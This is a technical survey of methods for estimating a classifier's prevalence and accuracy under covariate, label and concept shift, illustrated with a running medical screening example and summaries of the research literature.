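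Kernel mean matching, as described by Huang, Gretton and colleagues (2006) in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, chooses weights that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs, without a second classifier. Matching the means alone would not be enough. Suppose the source inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the target inputs are −1 and 1, and each value is equally common within its set. Both means are 0, so equal weights match them, but the right weights are 1.5, 0 and 1.5. Matching the mean of x² as well would rule out the equal weights. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and with a suitable kernel the method matches all such averages at once. For every point in the input space, it tries to make the weighted average similarity of the source cases to that point equal to the average similarity of the target cases.

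In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues proposed the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP. It chooses the function w whose logarithm has the highest average on the target inputs, subject to w averaging 1 on the source inputs. The constraint keeps w from growing without limit, because raising w at one input means lowering it at another. The optimum is q(x) / p(x). In the running example, KLIEP maximises 0.38 log w₁ + 0.62 log w₀ subject to 0.17w₁ + 0.83w₀ = 1, where w₁ is the weight of a flagged case and w₀ that of an unflagged one. The solution is again w₁ = 0.38 / 0.17 and w₀ = 0.62 / 0.83. The operator can tune settings such as the kernel width by checking how well the procedure performs on target inputs held back from the fit.

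*Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a least-squares version, which minimises the average of w² on the source minus twice the average of w on the target. Up to a constant, this is the mean squared difference between w and the true ratio, but it can be estimated without knowing that ratio.

All these methods get less accurate as the source and target populations become more different. Kimura and Hino describe a remedy by Rhodes and colleagues (2020), who build a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiply the results. In a model called sparse covariate shift, only a few features change and everything else keeps its distribution given those features, so the ratio depends only on those few features.

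### Inputs missing from the source

Suppose the clinic buys a new scanner, and 5% of target patients have a kind of image that no source patient has. The source data give no information about the risk of illness in patients with such images, so the classifier's accuracy on them could be anything from 0 to 100%. If its accuracy on the other 95% is 78.4%, its overall accuracy lies between 74.5% and 79.5%, and more source data would not narrow this range.

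The covariate shift assumption may still hold formally, as it did in Ben-David and colleagues' example of alternating points. The Pennsylvania slides classify the change from daytime to night-time driving as a covariate shift. But if no training images were taken at night, the assumption gives no estimate of accuracy at night.

Either estimator may fail to reveal the problem. The averaging estimator uses the posterior model, which extrapolates to the new images and returns a probability for each. The reweighting estimator leaves the new patients out because no source case represents them. If the weights are correct, their average over the source cases is 0.95 instead of 1, which is a warning. KLIEP removes this warning by forcing the average to be 1. The common practice of dividing by the sum of the weights also removes it, and amounts to assuming that the classifier is as accurate on the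 new patients as on the rest. The operator can look for such patients directly by training a classifier to tell source from target, which should assign them to the target with near certainty.

### Uneven weights

Even when every target input can occur at the source, a few source cases may carry most of the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

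The effective sample size, n_eff, is n when all weights are equal and 1 when one case has all the weight. Correct weights average 1 over the source, so in a large sample n_eff is n divided by the mean squared weight. In the running example, the mean squared weight is 0.38² / 0.17 + 0.62² / 0.83 = 1.31, so n_eff is 76% of n. By this measure, 1,000 labelled source cases are equivalent to about 762 labelled target cases.

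n_eff is approximate because it ignores where the classifier makes its errors. If the weights are known exactly, the reweighting estimator in the running example has the precision of 714 labelled target cases, somewhat fewer than the n_eff of 762. But n_eff still shows when the weights are badly uneven. Suppose half of the target inputs are of a kind that makes up only 1% of the source. Each source case of that kind has a weight of 50, and n_eff falls to 4% of n. About 10 of every 1,000 labelled source cases then determine half of the estimate.

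Rare cases with large weights can also make estimates of the error too low more often than too high. Kimura and Hino cite experiments by Kouw and Loog (2016) in which various weighted estimates were consistently below the true error. Samples that happen to contain no rare cases could produce this pattern. If a kind of input makes up 0.1% of the source, 61% of samples of 500 contain none of it. If the classifier does badly on such inputs, those samples make it look too good. A few samples would make it look much too bad, so the estimate could be right on average and still usually be too optimistic.

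To make the weights more even, Shimodaira proposed raising them to a power between 0 and 1, and Yamada and colleagues (2013) divide q(x) by a mixture of p(x) and q(x) instead of by p(x) alone, which limits how large a weight can get. Both methods make the estimate more stable but add bias, which can be acceptable when training a model but is more of a problem when estimating accuracy. In the running example, taking the square root of each weight raises the effective sample size from 76% to 94% of n. With the new weights divided by their sum, the estimated accuracy also rises from 78.4% to 84.4%. The source accuracy is 89%, so an operator would see less than half of the loss in accuracy.

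### Errors in the posterior

The averaging estimator uses no weights, but its error is the average error in the posterior, p̂ − p, over the target inputs, plus sampling noise. Suppose a model puts the risk of illness at 57% instead of 47% among flagged people, and at 0.4% instead of 2.4% among people without a flag. In the source, the two errors cancel, and the model's average risk matches the true prevalence of 10%. In the target, where flags are more common, they no longer cancel, and the estimated prevalence is 2.5 points too high. The estimated accuracy is 5 points too high, because both errors make the classifier's decisions look more reliable than they are.

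*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* cites Card and Smith (2018) for the observation that poorly calibrated posteriors give poor estimates of prevalence. But good calibration at the source is not enough. A model that gives everyone the source prevalence of 10% is calibrated there, but its average over the target is still 10%, not 19.4%. The estimator needs accurate probabilities at each input, especially where target inputs are common. Source cases may be scarce in those regions, as Storkey warned in 2009. Weighting the source cases while fitting the posterior can help there, but it brings back the uneven weights that the averaging estimator otherwise avoids.

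### A feature that nobody recorded

An unrecorded feature, like age in the earlier disease example, can make a covariate shift look like a concept shift. For example, a test might screen for an infection that spreads within households. The infection affects 50% of people with an infected housemate and 10% of everyone else. The share of people with an infected housemate rises from 20% in the source to 60% in the target.

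| | Share at source | Share in target | Infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected housemate | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| No infected housemate | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| **Everyone, at source** | | | 18% |
| **Everyone, in target** | | | 34% |

If the clinic asks about housemates, the shift is a covariate shift. The weights are 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 for people with an infected housemate and 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 for the others. Reweighting the source labels gives an infection rate of 0.20 × 0.50 × 3 + 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 34%, which is correct. The effective sample size is half of n.

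Now suppose the clinic records only age and sex, and that infected housemates are equally common and equally risky at every age and for both sexes. The infection rate then rises from 18% to 34% for every combination of age and sex. If the mix of ages and sexes stays the same, the change is a pure concept shift in the clinic's data. All the weights are 1, and both estimators give an infection rate of 18%. The accuracy of a classifier that labels everyone uninfected falls from 82% to 66%, and no amount of data on age and sex would reveal the drop.

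The infection itself is the same in both versions of the story. So when a posterior appears to have changed, one remedy is to look for a feature that would explain the change and start recording it. This helps only if the clinic can also obtain that feature for its labelled source cases; otherwise it cannot learn the rates of 50% and 10%.

### Which summaries keep the assumption

A monitoring system may receive only a summary of the inputs, such as a subset of the features, the classifier's decisions, its scores, or an embedding (a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the input). Unlike label shift, covariate shift in the full inputs remains covariate shift in only some of these summaries, and Tasche gives the exact condition.

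Let T(x) be the summary of input x. Covariate shift in the full inputs carries over to the summary, for every target whose inputs can all occur at the source, if and only if

p(y | T(x)) = p(y | x)

for essentially every source input x. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient: anyone who knows T(x) would learn nothing more about the label from x itself.

A sufficient summary preserves covariate shift because all inputs with the same summary t have the same posterior, so changing how common each input is cannot change their average posterior. Conversely, if some inputs with the same summary have different posteriors, selecting only the riskier ones from the source gives a target with a higher risk given the summary. This target still satisfies covariate shift for the full inputs, because the selection depends only on the inputs. In the previous section's example, 70% of clear flagged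 cases and 24% of borderline ones were ill, so if only clear cases remained, the risk given a flag would rise from 47% to 70%.

A yes-or-no decision is almost never sufficient, because the posterior takes more than two values whenever any input is continuous and carries information about the label. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* gives an example with a single input and 30% positives at the source. The input follows a bell curve with spread 1 in each class, centred on 0 for negatives and 1.5 for positives. The target inputs form a wider bell curve centred on 2.5, which gives a true target prevalence of 76% under covariate shift. An operator who sees only the decisions of the most accurate source classifier, and assumes that the share of positives behind each decision is unchanged, would estimate 63%. Changing the classifier's threshold would raise this estimate to at most about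 65%.

Probing estimates the average posterior by combining decisions at many thresholds, because decisions at a single threshold are not enough. For each threshold t, one trains a classifier to flag the inputs whose posterior exceeds t. An input with a posterior of 0.7 is flagged at 70% of evenly spaced thresholds, so the average share of flags approximates the average posterior. Tasche proposed probing for estimating prevalence under covariate shift in 2022, when nobody had tested it thoroughly for that purpose.

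A score is sufficient if the posterior can be calculated from it, even if the score is badly calibrated. For example, the square of the posterior is sufficient, because the operator can recover the posterior by comparing scores with labels in the source data. But a score that assigns 0.6 to some inputs with a risk of 40% and others with a risk of 80% is not sufficient, because recalibration cannot separate the two groups. The same condition applies to embeddings. Johansson and colleagues (2019) wrote that covariate shift generally carries over to a representation only if the original input can be reconstructed from it. Tasche's theorem requires less, because it allows the embedding to discard any information that does not help predict the label.

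Some methods train an embedding to have the same distribution in source and target. Matching the distributions does not make the embedding sufficient, and the posteriors can still differ. A monitor that compares only such embeddings would detect no change, even if accuracy had changed.

For one particular target, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the weight w(x) is unrelated to the label among source cases with the same summary. For example, if clear and borderline flagged cases became more common by the same factor, they would have the same weight, and 47% of flagged people would still be ill. An operator who has only scores or embeddings cannot check this condition, because that requires estimating the weights from the full inputs.

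### Source labels for selected cases only

Both estimators so far assume that the labelled source cases represent the source population. Hospitals often break this assumption, because a patient's result exists only if a doctor ordered the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* shows how to estimate a model's average loss on the target in this situation. Let L be the loss on a source case, let D be 1 if the case has a label and 0 if it does not, and let π(x) be the chance that a source case with input x has a label. Then

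target loss = average over source cases of [q(x) / p(x)] · [D / π(x)] · L

Each labelled case is weighted to account for both the unlabelled source cases with the same input and how common that input is in the target. If an input is twice as common in the target as in the source, and half of the source cases with that input have labels, each of those labelled cases gets a weight of four.

The formula requires covariate shift and three further assumptions. First, among source cases with the same recorded inputs, whether a case is labeled must be unrelated to its true label. Second, every kind of source case must have some minimum chance, above zero, of being labeled. Third, there must be a limit on how much more common any input is in the target than in the source.

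The paper's estimator combines averaging with reweighting. It first fits a model μ̂(x) of the expected loss to the labelled source cases and averages it over the target inputs. It then corrects this average by the model's errors on the labelled source cases:

estimate = (1/m) Σⱼ μ̂(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [ŵ(xᵢ) / π̂(xᵢ)] · (Lᵢ − μ̂(xᵢ))

The second sum runs over the labelled source cases, while n counts all source cases. If μ̂ is right, the errors average to zero whatever the weights are. The correction also removes any bias in μ̂ if the weights are right. When both are somewhat wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so it can be small even if neither is very accurate. This approach, which statisticians call double machine learning, fits the models on different data from those used for the final average, so that the same noise does not enter twice.

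The paper tests the estimator on intensive-care records from several American hospitals. One experiment uses real patients but simulates their outcomes and which labels are available, so the true loss is known. About 30% of source patients have labels, and older patients have a higher risk and are less likely to be labelled. A model trained at one hospital is then tested on patients at three others with a different mix of ages and ethnicities. The new estimator has the least bias at all three. An estimator that corrects only for covariate shift overstates the loss, and its error grows as labelling becomes more selective. One that corrects only for missing labels is roughly unbiased unless the patient mix changes.

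The advantage is less clear in total error, which includes random variation as well as bias. Correcting only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, as did correcting only for missing labels at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods. Each setting had only 20 simulated repetitions.

A further experiment uses real test results, such as markers of heart damage, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For low blood oxygen at one hospital and a marker of cardiac stress at two hospitals, the new estimate of the loss was significantly higher than the estimate that ignored covariate shift. The true loss for untested patients is unknown, so the experiment shows that the choice of method matters but not which estimate is correct.

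In simulations that broke the assumptions one at a time, the estimator performed well despite large weights and source cases that had no chance of a label. Like all the other estimators, it became increasingly biased when the posterior changed or when an unrecorded variable affected both the outcome and the chance of a label. Such a variable could easily affect the hospital data, because doctors order tests partly on the basis of how ill a patient looks. In the experiment with real results, the prediction model's inputs were demographics, admission details and the type of intensive-care unit, none of which fully records how ill a patient looks.

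## Label shift

Under label shift, the target differs from the source only in how common each class is. An operator who knows the target class proportions can calculate everything else about the target from the source data, including any classifier's accuracy. The difficulty is finding those proportions from unlabeled inputs.

The label shift assumption is most plausible when the label causes the inputs. In *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, Chow (2022) gives the example of two populations in different places, one with more disease than the other. Sick people have similar temperatures and heart rates in both places because the disease affects the body in the same way. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) note that developers often train image classifiers on equal numbers of each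 class, although the classes are rarely equally common in use.

### The target as a mixture

With K classes, label shift makes the target input distribution a mixture of the source's class-conditional distributions:

q(x) = q(1) · p(x | 1) + … + q(K) · p(x | K)

The target inputs reveal q(x), and the labelled source data reveal p(x | y) for every class they contain. If the source data include every target class, only the target class proportions q(1), …, q(K) are unknown. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that only one set of proportions is consistent with q(x) if the distributions p(x | y) are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights.

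To see why, suppose that another set of proportions, r(1), …, r(K), produces the same q(x). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

0 = [q(1) − r(1)] · p(x | 1) + … + [q(K) − r(K)] · p(x | K)

for every x. By linear independence each bracket is zero, so the two sets are the same. (For continuous inputs, the definition has to ignore differences on sets of inputs with probability zero.)

Suppose the distributions p(x | y) are linearly dependent. Then some coefficients v(1), …, v(K), not all zero, make the sum of v(y) · p(x | y) zero at every input. Each distribution sums to 1 over all inputs, so the coefficients sum to 0. If every class occurs in the target, adding a small enough multiple of these coefficients to the true class proportions gives different proportions that are still positive, sum to 1 and give the same distribution of inputs.

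With two classes, linear independence fails only if both have the same input distribution, but with three it can fail even if one class has a different distribution from the other two. Suppose a clinic records only whether patients have a fever, and 70% of people with flu, 70% of people with a cold and 10% of healthy people have one. If 40% of target patients have a fever, half of all target patients are ill, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. But the share with flu could be anything from 0 to 50%, because the fever rate depends only on the combined share of patients with flu or a cold.

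Accuracy may then be unidentifiable too. A classifier that predicts "flu" for everyone with a fever and "healthy" for everyone else is 45% accurate if all the ill have colds and 80% accurate if they all have flu. If the clinic merges colds and flu into one class, the classifier is 80% accurate however many of the ill have each.

### The confusion-matrix estimator

The mixture equation is hard to use directly when the inputs are images or long texts, because estimating p(x | y) would take far too much data. A classifier's predictions are much simpler than its inputs, and under label shift their distribution given the label also stays the same, as does that of any other summary of the inputs.

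Let C be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source cases that belong to class j and receive prediction i. Let μ list the share of target cases that receive each prediction, and let w list the importance weights, q(y) / p(y). Then

C · w = μ, so w = C⁻¹ · μ

In the running example, with w₁ for the ill and w₀ for the healthy, the equations are

0.08w₁ + 0.09w₀ = 0.38
0.02w₁ + 0.81w₀ = 0.62

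The solution is w₁ = 4 and w₀ = 2/3. Multiplying these by the source prevalences of 10% and 90% gives 40% ill and 60% healthy, as before.

Lipton and colleagues named this method black-box shift estimation. After submitting their paper, they learned that Buck and Gart had anticipated it in a 1966 paper on screening tests, and that Saerens and colleagues, and later George Forman (2008), had revisited it.

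The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate and badly calibrated, because the equations use its measured error rates, not its confidence scores. For example, a classifier that swapped the two labels would flag 20% of the ill and 90% of the healthy, so its source accuracy would be 11%. In the target it would flag 62% of people, and solving 0.20π + 0.90(1 − π) = 0.62 again gives a prevalence of 40%.

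However, C must be invertible, which means that the classes' prediction rates are linearly independent. Lipton and colleagues suggest that this holds whenever each prediction is more common in its own class than in any other. That is true for two classes but not always for four, as these invented rates show:

| True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Predicted D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
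| A | 40% | 35% | 10% | 15% |
| B | 15% | 40% | 35% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 15% | 40% | 35% |
| D | 35% | 10% | 15% | 40% |

Each prediction is most common in its own class. But the classifier makes each prediction 25% of the time on a target split equally between A and C, and also on one split equally between B and D, so prediction frequencies can't distinguish the two targets. The operator should therefore check directly whether the matrix is invertible.

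A rare class can also make C impossible to invert if the classifier never predicts it. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the average predicted probabilities instead of the decisions, since a class can receive some probability without ever being the top choice. The operator can instead merge classes, which gives up estimating their separate frequencies but may keep the estimates for the other classes accurate.

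### How errors in the predictions grow

With two classes, the error in estimated prevalence equals the error in the flag rate divided by sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the running example the divisor is 0.70, so an error of one point in the flag rate becomes an error of 1.4 points in prevalence. If sensitivity and specificity were both 55%, it would become an error of 10 points.

With more classes, the smallest singular value of C, written σ, has the same role. If two sets of weights differ by a distance d, their prediction shares differ by at least σ · d. When σ is small, different weights can produce nearly the same shares, and a small error in the measured shares can move the solution by up to 1/σ times as much. In the running example, σ is 0.077. It would be 0.1 (the share of the rarer class) for a perfect classifier and 0.014 for the classifier with rates of 55%.

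Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability and enough source data,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c / σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + K · log m / m)

Here ŵ is the estimate, n is the number of labelled source cases behind the matrix, m is the number of target inputs and c is a constant. The error shrinks as either sample grows, but a large target sample cannot make up for a small source sample. The term ‖w‖² is large when some classes have become much more common. Developers who can choose the class mix of their source data should therefore make the classes equally common. Those with several classifiers can pick the one with the largest σ.

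The bound is much too loose to serve as a margin of error. With the constant of 80 in the proof and a million cases from each population, the bound on the error in the running example's estimated weights is about 1.8, while the typical error would be below 0.02.

Lipton and colleagues tested the confusion-matrix estimator on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by resampling the digits in new proportions. They compared it with a version of kernel mean matching for label shift, which they could not run on more than about 8,000 cases. The confusion-matrix estimates improved faster than the kernel estimates as the samples grew.

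### The maximum-likelihood estimator

Saerens and colleagues proposed another estimator in their 2002 paper, which uses the classifier's scores instead of its decisions. It looks for the proportions under which the observed target inputs are most probable. Under label shift,

q(x) = p(x) · [w₁ · p(1 | x) + … + w_K · p(K | x)]

The factor p(x) does not depend on the weights, so the estimator can ignore it. It maximises the average, over the target inputs, of

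log [w₁ · p(1 | x) + … + w_K · p(K | x)]

The weights must be nonnegative and average to 1 over the source. The operator needs only the posterior, not the distribution of inputs within each class.

Saerens and colleagues find the maximum with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, or EM:

1. Take the source prevalences as the current estimate.
2. For each target case, multiply the source posterior of each class by the currently estimated prevalence of that class divided by its source prevalence. Rescale the results to sum to 1.
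3. Average these probabilities over the target cases to get a new estimate of the prevalences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the running example, the source posteriors are 8/17 for flagged people and 2/83 for unflagged people. In each round, the new estimate is 0.38 times the updated risk among flagged people plus 0.62 times the updated risk among unflagged people.

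| Round | Current prevalence | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged | New prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 47.1% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 65.8% | 5.1% | 28.1% |
| 3 | 28.1% | 75.8% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 33.8% | 80.3% | 10.2% | 36.8% |
| Limit | 40% | 84.2% | 12.9% | 40% |

The first round leaves the posteriors unchanged because the estimated prevalences are still those of the source. It therefore returns the average source posterior over the target inputs, 19.4%, which is exactly the prevalence under covariate shift. In later rounds, the estimated prevalence rises and everyone's estimated risk rises with it, as it should under label shift.

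The log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so any local maximum is also a global maximum, and other optimisation methods give the same answer. With the flag as the only input, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the prevalence equals the confusion-matrix estimate whenever the latter lies between 0 and 1. If only 8% of people in the target population were flagged, less than the 10% expected if everyone were healthy, the confusion-matrix estimate would be −2.9% and the maximum-likelihood estimate would be 0. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before using them.

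### Calibration and the comparison of the two estimators

The maximum-likelihood estimator assumes that the classifier's scores are true source posteriors, so errors in the scores can bias it. The miscalibrated model from the discussion of covariate shift puts the risk at 57% among flagged people and 0.4% among the rest, instead of 47% and 2.4%. These scores imply a sensitivity of about 97%, and at that sensitivity fewer ill people would produce the same number of flags. Even with very large samples, the estimator therefore gives a prevalence of 34% instead of 40%. The confusion-matrix estimator uses the measured sensitivity of 80% and still gives 40%.

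Garg and colleagues derive a formula for a similar case. Two classes are equally common at the source, a classifier is right about a share s of each, and it always claims confidence c in its prediction. If the first class makes up a share α of the target, the estimate of α is off by

|(1 − 2α) · (s − c) / (1 − 2c)|

The error grows with the miscalibration and the size of the shift. If the classifier's confidence is 95% but it is right 84% of the time, and a class's true share is 90%, the estimated share is about 80%.

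Garg and colleagues prove that the estimator converges to the true value if the scores are calibrated and the score distributions of the classes are linearly independent. The scores need not equal the true posterior at each input. For calibrated scores, the distributions are linearly independent exactly when the confusion matrix built from average predicted probabilities is invertible.

With more than two classes, calibration here means that among cases given the same full list of probabilities, each class's share matches its listed probability. Checking each class separately is not enough. Garg and colleagues construct a three-class example that passes the separate checks but still gives wrong estimates. The true target shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, but even with unlimited data the estimates are 83.5%, 8.0% and 8.4%.

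Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so the operator usually has to recalibrate the scores on labelled source cases not used in training. Garg and colleagues use bias-corrected temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of each probability by a common number, adds a constant for each class, and converts the results back to probabilities that sum to 1. They cite experiments by Alexandari and colleagues in which maximum likelihood did worse than the confusion-matrix method with raw network scores but much better after this adjustment.

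Garg and colleagues explain why recalibrated maximum likelihood does better than the confusion-matrix method. Both methods weight the source cases so that a summary of them matches the same summary of the target cases. The confusion-matrix method summarises each case by its predicted class, and maximum likelihood by its calibrated scores. Replacing a case's scores with the observed class shares among cases with the same predicted class also calibrates them, but coarsely, because it treats confident and doubtful predictions of that class alike.

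They tested this explanation on simulated bell curves, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, drawing 100 datasets for each setting. Recalibrated maximum likelihood had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the confusion-matrix method, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage disappeared when they gave maximum likelihood only the coarse scores from the confusion matrix, so it came from the finer scores, not from the choice of what to maximise.

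Their error bound has two terms. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the size of the target sample. The other depends on the remaining miscalibration, which more target data do not reduce. Finer scores can also be harder to calibrate when labelled source cases are scarce. In the bell-curve experiment, which used the true posterior, dividing the scores into more bins always helped, but the researchers warn that more bins could lead to overfitting when source data are limited.

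Newer estimators reportedly improve on these results. Chow proves that his method has the smallest possible error in large samples within a family that includes both earlier estimators, and finds the largest improvement when target cases far outnumber source cases. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its method consistently beats EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at different levels of calibration and shift. But a benchmark made by resampling a labelled dataset satisfies label shift by construction. Such results show which estimator to prefer if the assumption holds, but provide little evidence about deployments where it may not.

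### From proportions to accuracy

The operator can estimate target accuracy by applying the estimated weights to the source cases that the classifier gets right. In the running example this gives 4 × 8% + 2/3 × 81% = 86%, as before. The operator can also estimate the weights with one classifier and use them to measure a second, as long as the labelled source data show how often the second is right within each class.

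Because sensitivity and specificity differ by only 10 points here, a 10-point error in prevalence changes the estimated accuracy by only one point.

Errors in the source rates matter more. With 1,000 target cases and exact source rates, the 95% margin of error is only about 0.4 points for accuracy and about 4.3 for prevalence. If the clinic estimates the rates from 1,000 labelled source cases, 100 of them ill, the margins grow to about 3.7 points for accuracy and 6.4 for prevalence. Most of the uncertainty about accuracy comes from measuring sensitivity on only 100 people, so labelling more ill source cases would reduce it far more than collecting more target inputs.

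### Uncertainty intervals

*From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) constructs intervals for the weights that are valid in finite samples. The method first puts an interval around each entry of the confusion matrix and each prediction share in the target. It then keeps every set of non-negative weights that satisfies the equations for some values within these intervals. Linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints, gives the limits for each weight.

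In the running example, suppose the clinic knows each of the four source shares to within one point and the flag rate to within three. For flagged people, the weights must then satisfy

0.09w₁ + 0.10w₀ ≥ 0.35 and 0.07w₁ + 0.08w₀ ≤ 0.41

A similar pair of constraints holds for people without a flag. Together they allow any weight for the ill between 3.0 and 5.3. If the source prevalence is exactly 10%, the target prevalence lies between 30% and 53%.

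An earlier method by Si and colleagues solved the equations by elimination, carrying an interval through each step. Li and colleagues prove that their own intervals are never wider than those from the earlier method. On synthetic data with 200 or more classes, the earlier method's intervals were typically about 1,900 times as wide.

They also used the weights to build prediction sets that should contain the true label 90% of the time. On resampled news articles with text and images, sets based on a single estimate of the weights contained the true label less than 90% of the time under the most extreme shifts. Sets that allowed for the whole range of plausible weights stayed above 90%, but were larger than sets built with the true weights.

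*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) takes a Bayesian approach to two-class problems. The method sorts the scores into eight bins with equal numbers of labelled source cases, and assumes only that the share of each class that falls in each bin is the same in the source and target data. It estimates these shares and the target prevalence together, so its intervals reflect uncertainty about both. In simulations, a systematic upward bias in the scores did not affect the method, because the bins depend only on the order of the scores.

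They compared the method with 11 others on simulated data, virus sequences labelled by resistance to HIV antibodies, product and film reviews, and datasets from two competitions. Its 90% intervals were usually the narrowest of those that contained the true prevalence often enough. EM came second, with intervals from bootstrapping, which repeats the estimate on resampled data. EM's point estimates were at least as accurate as the method's in most comparisons.

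The intervals may differ in width partly because they describe different quantities. Igiraneza and colleagues estimate the prevalence in the target sample itself, whereas bootstrapping the target cases also accounts for chance in which patients were sampled. With a perfect classifier, the prevalence among 250 sampled patients would be known exactly. If it were 40%, the prevalence in the population they came from would still be uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way at 90% confidence. This difference could help explain why the new method's advantage grew with better classifiers and smaller target samples. An operator therefore needs to decide which prevalence matters before comparing intervals.

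### New classes and changed classes

All these estimates and intervals depend on the label shift assumption and on having source examples of every class. Suppose a new disease appears in the target and the classifier flags everyone who has it. If 22% of people have the original disease, 14% have the new one and 64% are healthy, the flag rate is 0.22 × 0.80 + 0.14 + 0.64 × 0.10 = 38%. The estimators again give 40% for the prevalence of the original disease and 86% for accuracy. If a flag for the new disease counts as an error, the true accuracy is 75.2%.

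Even if the clinic knew that a new disease existed and that the classifier flags everyone who has it, a flag rate of 38% would be consistent with any prevalence of the original disease from 0 to 40%. Estimating the share of an unseen class requires a further assumption about what its inputs look like. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) uses a model that specifies only part of the form of the distributions. In simulations, its method gave consistent estimates of the class proportions, with confidence intervals, while an earlier method called PULSE was systematically biased, but this advantage depends on the model being correct.

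The appearance of a familiar class can also change. Suppose a milder strain of the disease spreads, so that 70% of people are ill and the classifier flags only 50% of the ill. The flag rate is again 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 38%. The estimates are still 40% for prevalence and 86% for accuracy, but the true values are 70% and 62%. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. With two classes and one flag rate, some prevalence fits any flag rate between 10% and 80%, so the fit can't reveal the error.

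Li and colleagues treated driving images from Singapore as the source and images from Boston as the target. Even with the true weights, their prediction sets contained the right label less than 90% of the time, so they conclude that label shift probably does not hold between the two cities. Sets that allowed for uncertain weights reached 90%, but only because they were wide enough to make up for some of the error. Larger samples narrow the intervals and so reduce this protection.

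### Prevalences that keep changing

So far, the class proportions in the target data have been fixed. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies proportions that change continually. In its example, a model distinguishes flu from hay fever. The symptoms of each stay the same all year, but which is more common depends on the season and any outbreak. The model has to diagnose each patient on arrival and never receives the true label.

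They show that even a single unlabelled case gives an unbiased estimate of the current class proportions. The estimate comes from solving the confusion-matrix equations as if every target case had received the same prediction as that one. In the running example, a flagged person gives a prevalence estimate of (1 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 129%, and an unflagged person gives (0 − 0.10) / 0.70 = −14%. Neither is a possible prevalence, but when 38% of people are flagged, the estimates average 40%. The same method estimates accuracy. A flagged person gives an estimate of 77.1% and an unflagged person 91.4%, which average 86% at the same flag rate.

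A monitor can average these values over the most recent cases. Lipton and colleagues noted that a longer window reduces noise but makes the estimate less current. Suppose the prevalence in the running example is near 40% and rises by one percentage point every 1,000 cases.

| Cases in the window | Sampling error (95%) | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±14 points | 0.05 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | 0.5 points |
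| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | 5 points |

Wu and colleagues tested windows of these three lengths and found inconsistent performance, especially when a window was as long as a cycle in the class proportions. For example, a window of exactly one year would average out the seasonal changes that the monitor is meant to track.

They propose two ways to adapt the classifier. One averages all past estimates. The other, online gradient descent, adjusts the class weights after each case in the direction that reduces the estimated error. Under assumptions that include a known confusion matrix, the average error of either method after T cases exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most an amount roughly proportional to 1/√T. This guarantee is modest because fixed weights cannot adapt to seasonal changes. In tests on CIFAR-10 with simulated shifts and on research papers submitted over many years, both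 methods consistently matched or beat the best fixed weights, and gradient descent was the most accurate on average.

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu, 2025) adapts EM to streaming data by replacing the pass over all target cases with a running update. On the image collections CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the fixed-batch version's estimates were up to 40% closer to the true class proportions, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, than those of the best earlier methods, and the streaming version's were up to 12% closer. Like the simpler averages, the streaming version can track changes in class proportions only while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

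## Concept shift

The definition of concept shift does not limit how far the posterior may move or in which direction. In a pure case, suppose the disease in the running example becomes rarer while a harmless infection with the same findings spreads, so the classifier still flags 17% of people. If the share of flagged people who are ill falls from 47% to 10%, and the risk among everyone else stays at 2.4%, accuracy falls from 89% to 82.7% and nine in ten flags are false alarms, but the operator sees the same flag rate as before.

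### Why inputs alone cannot reveal it

Let T be any statistic that a monitor computes from target inputs, such as the flag rate, the average confidence, or the share of cases on which two models disagree. The monitor may also use the labelled source data. The classifier computes its scores and decisions from the inputs, so they add no information beyond the inputs themselves. The distribution of T therefore depends only on the source data and on q(x). If q(x) = p(x), T has the same distribution as it would with no shift.

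A label-free test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time will also raise an alarm 5% of the time under a pure concept shift, however large the batch and however much accuracy falls. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) makes this argument about monitors for fraud and credit decisions, and concludes that no combination of label-free signals can detect such a shift.

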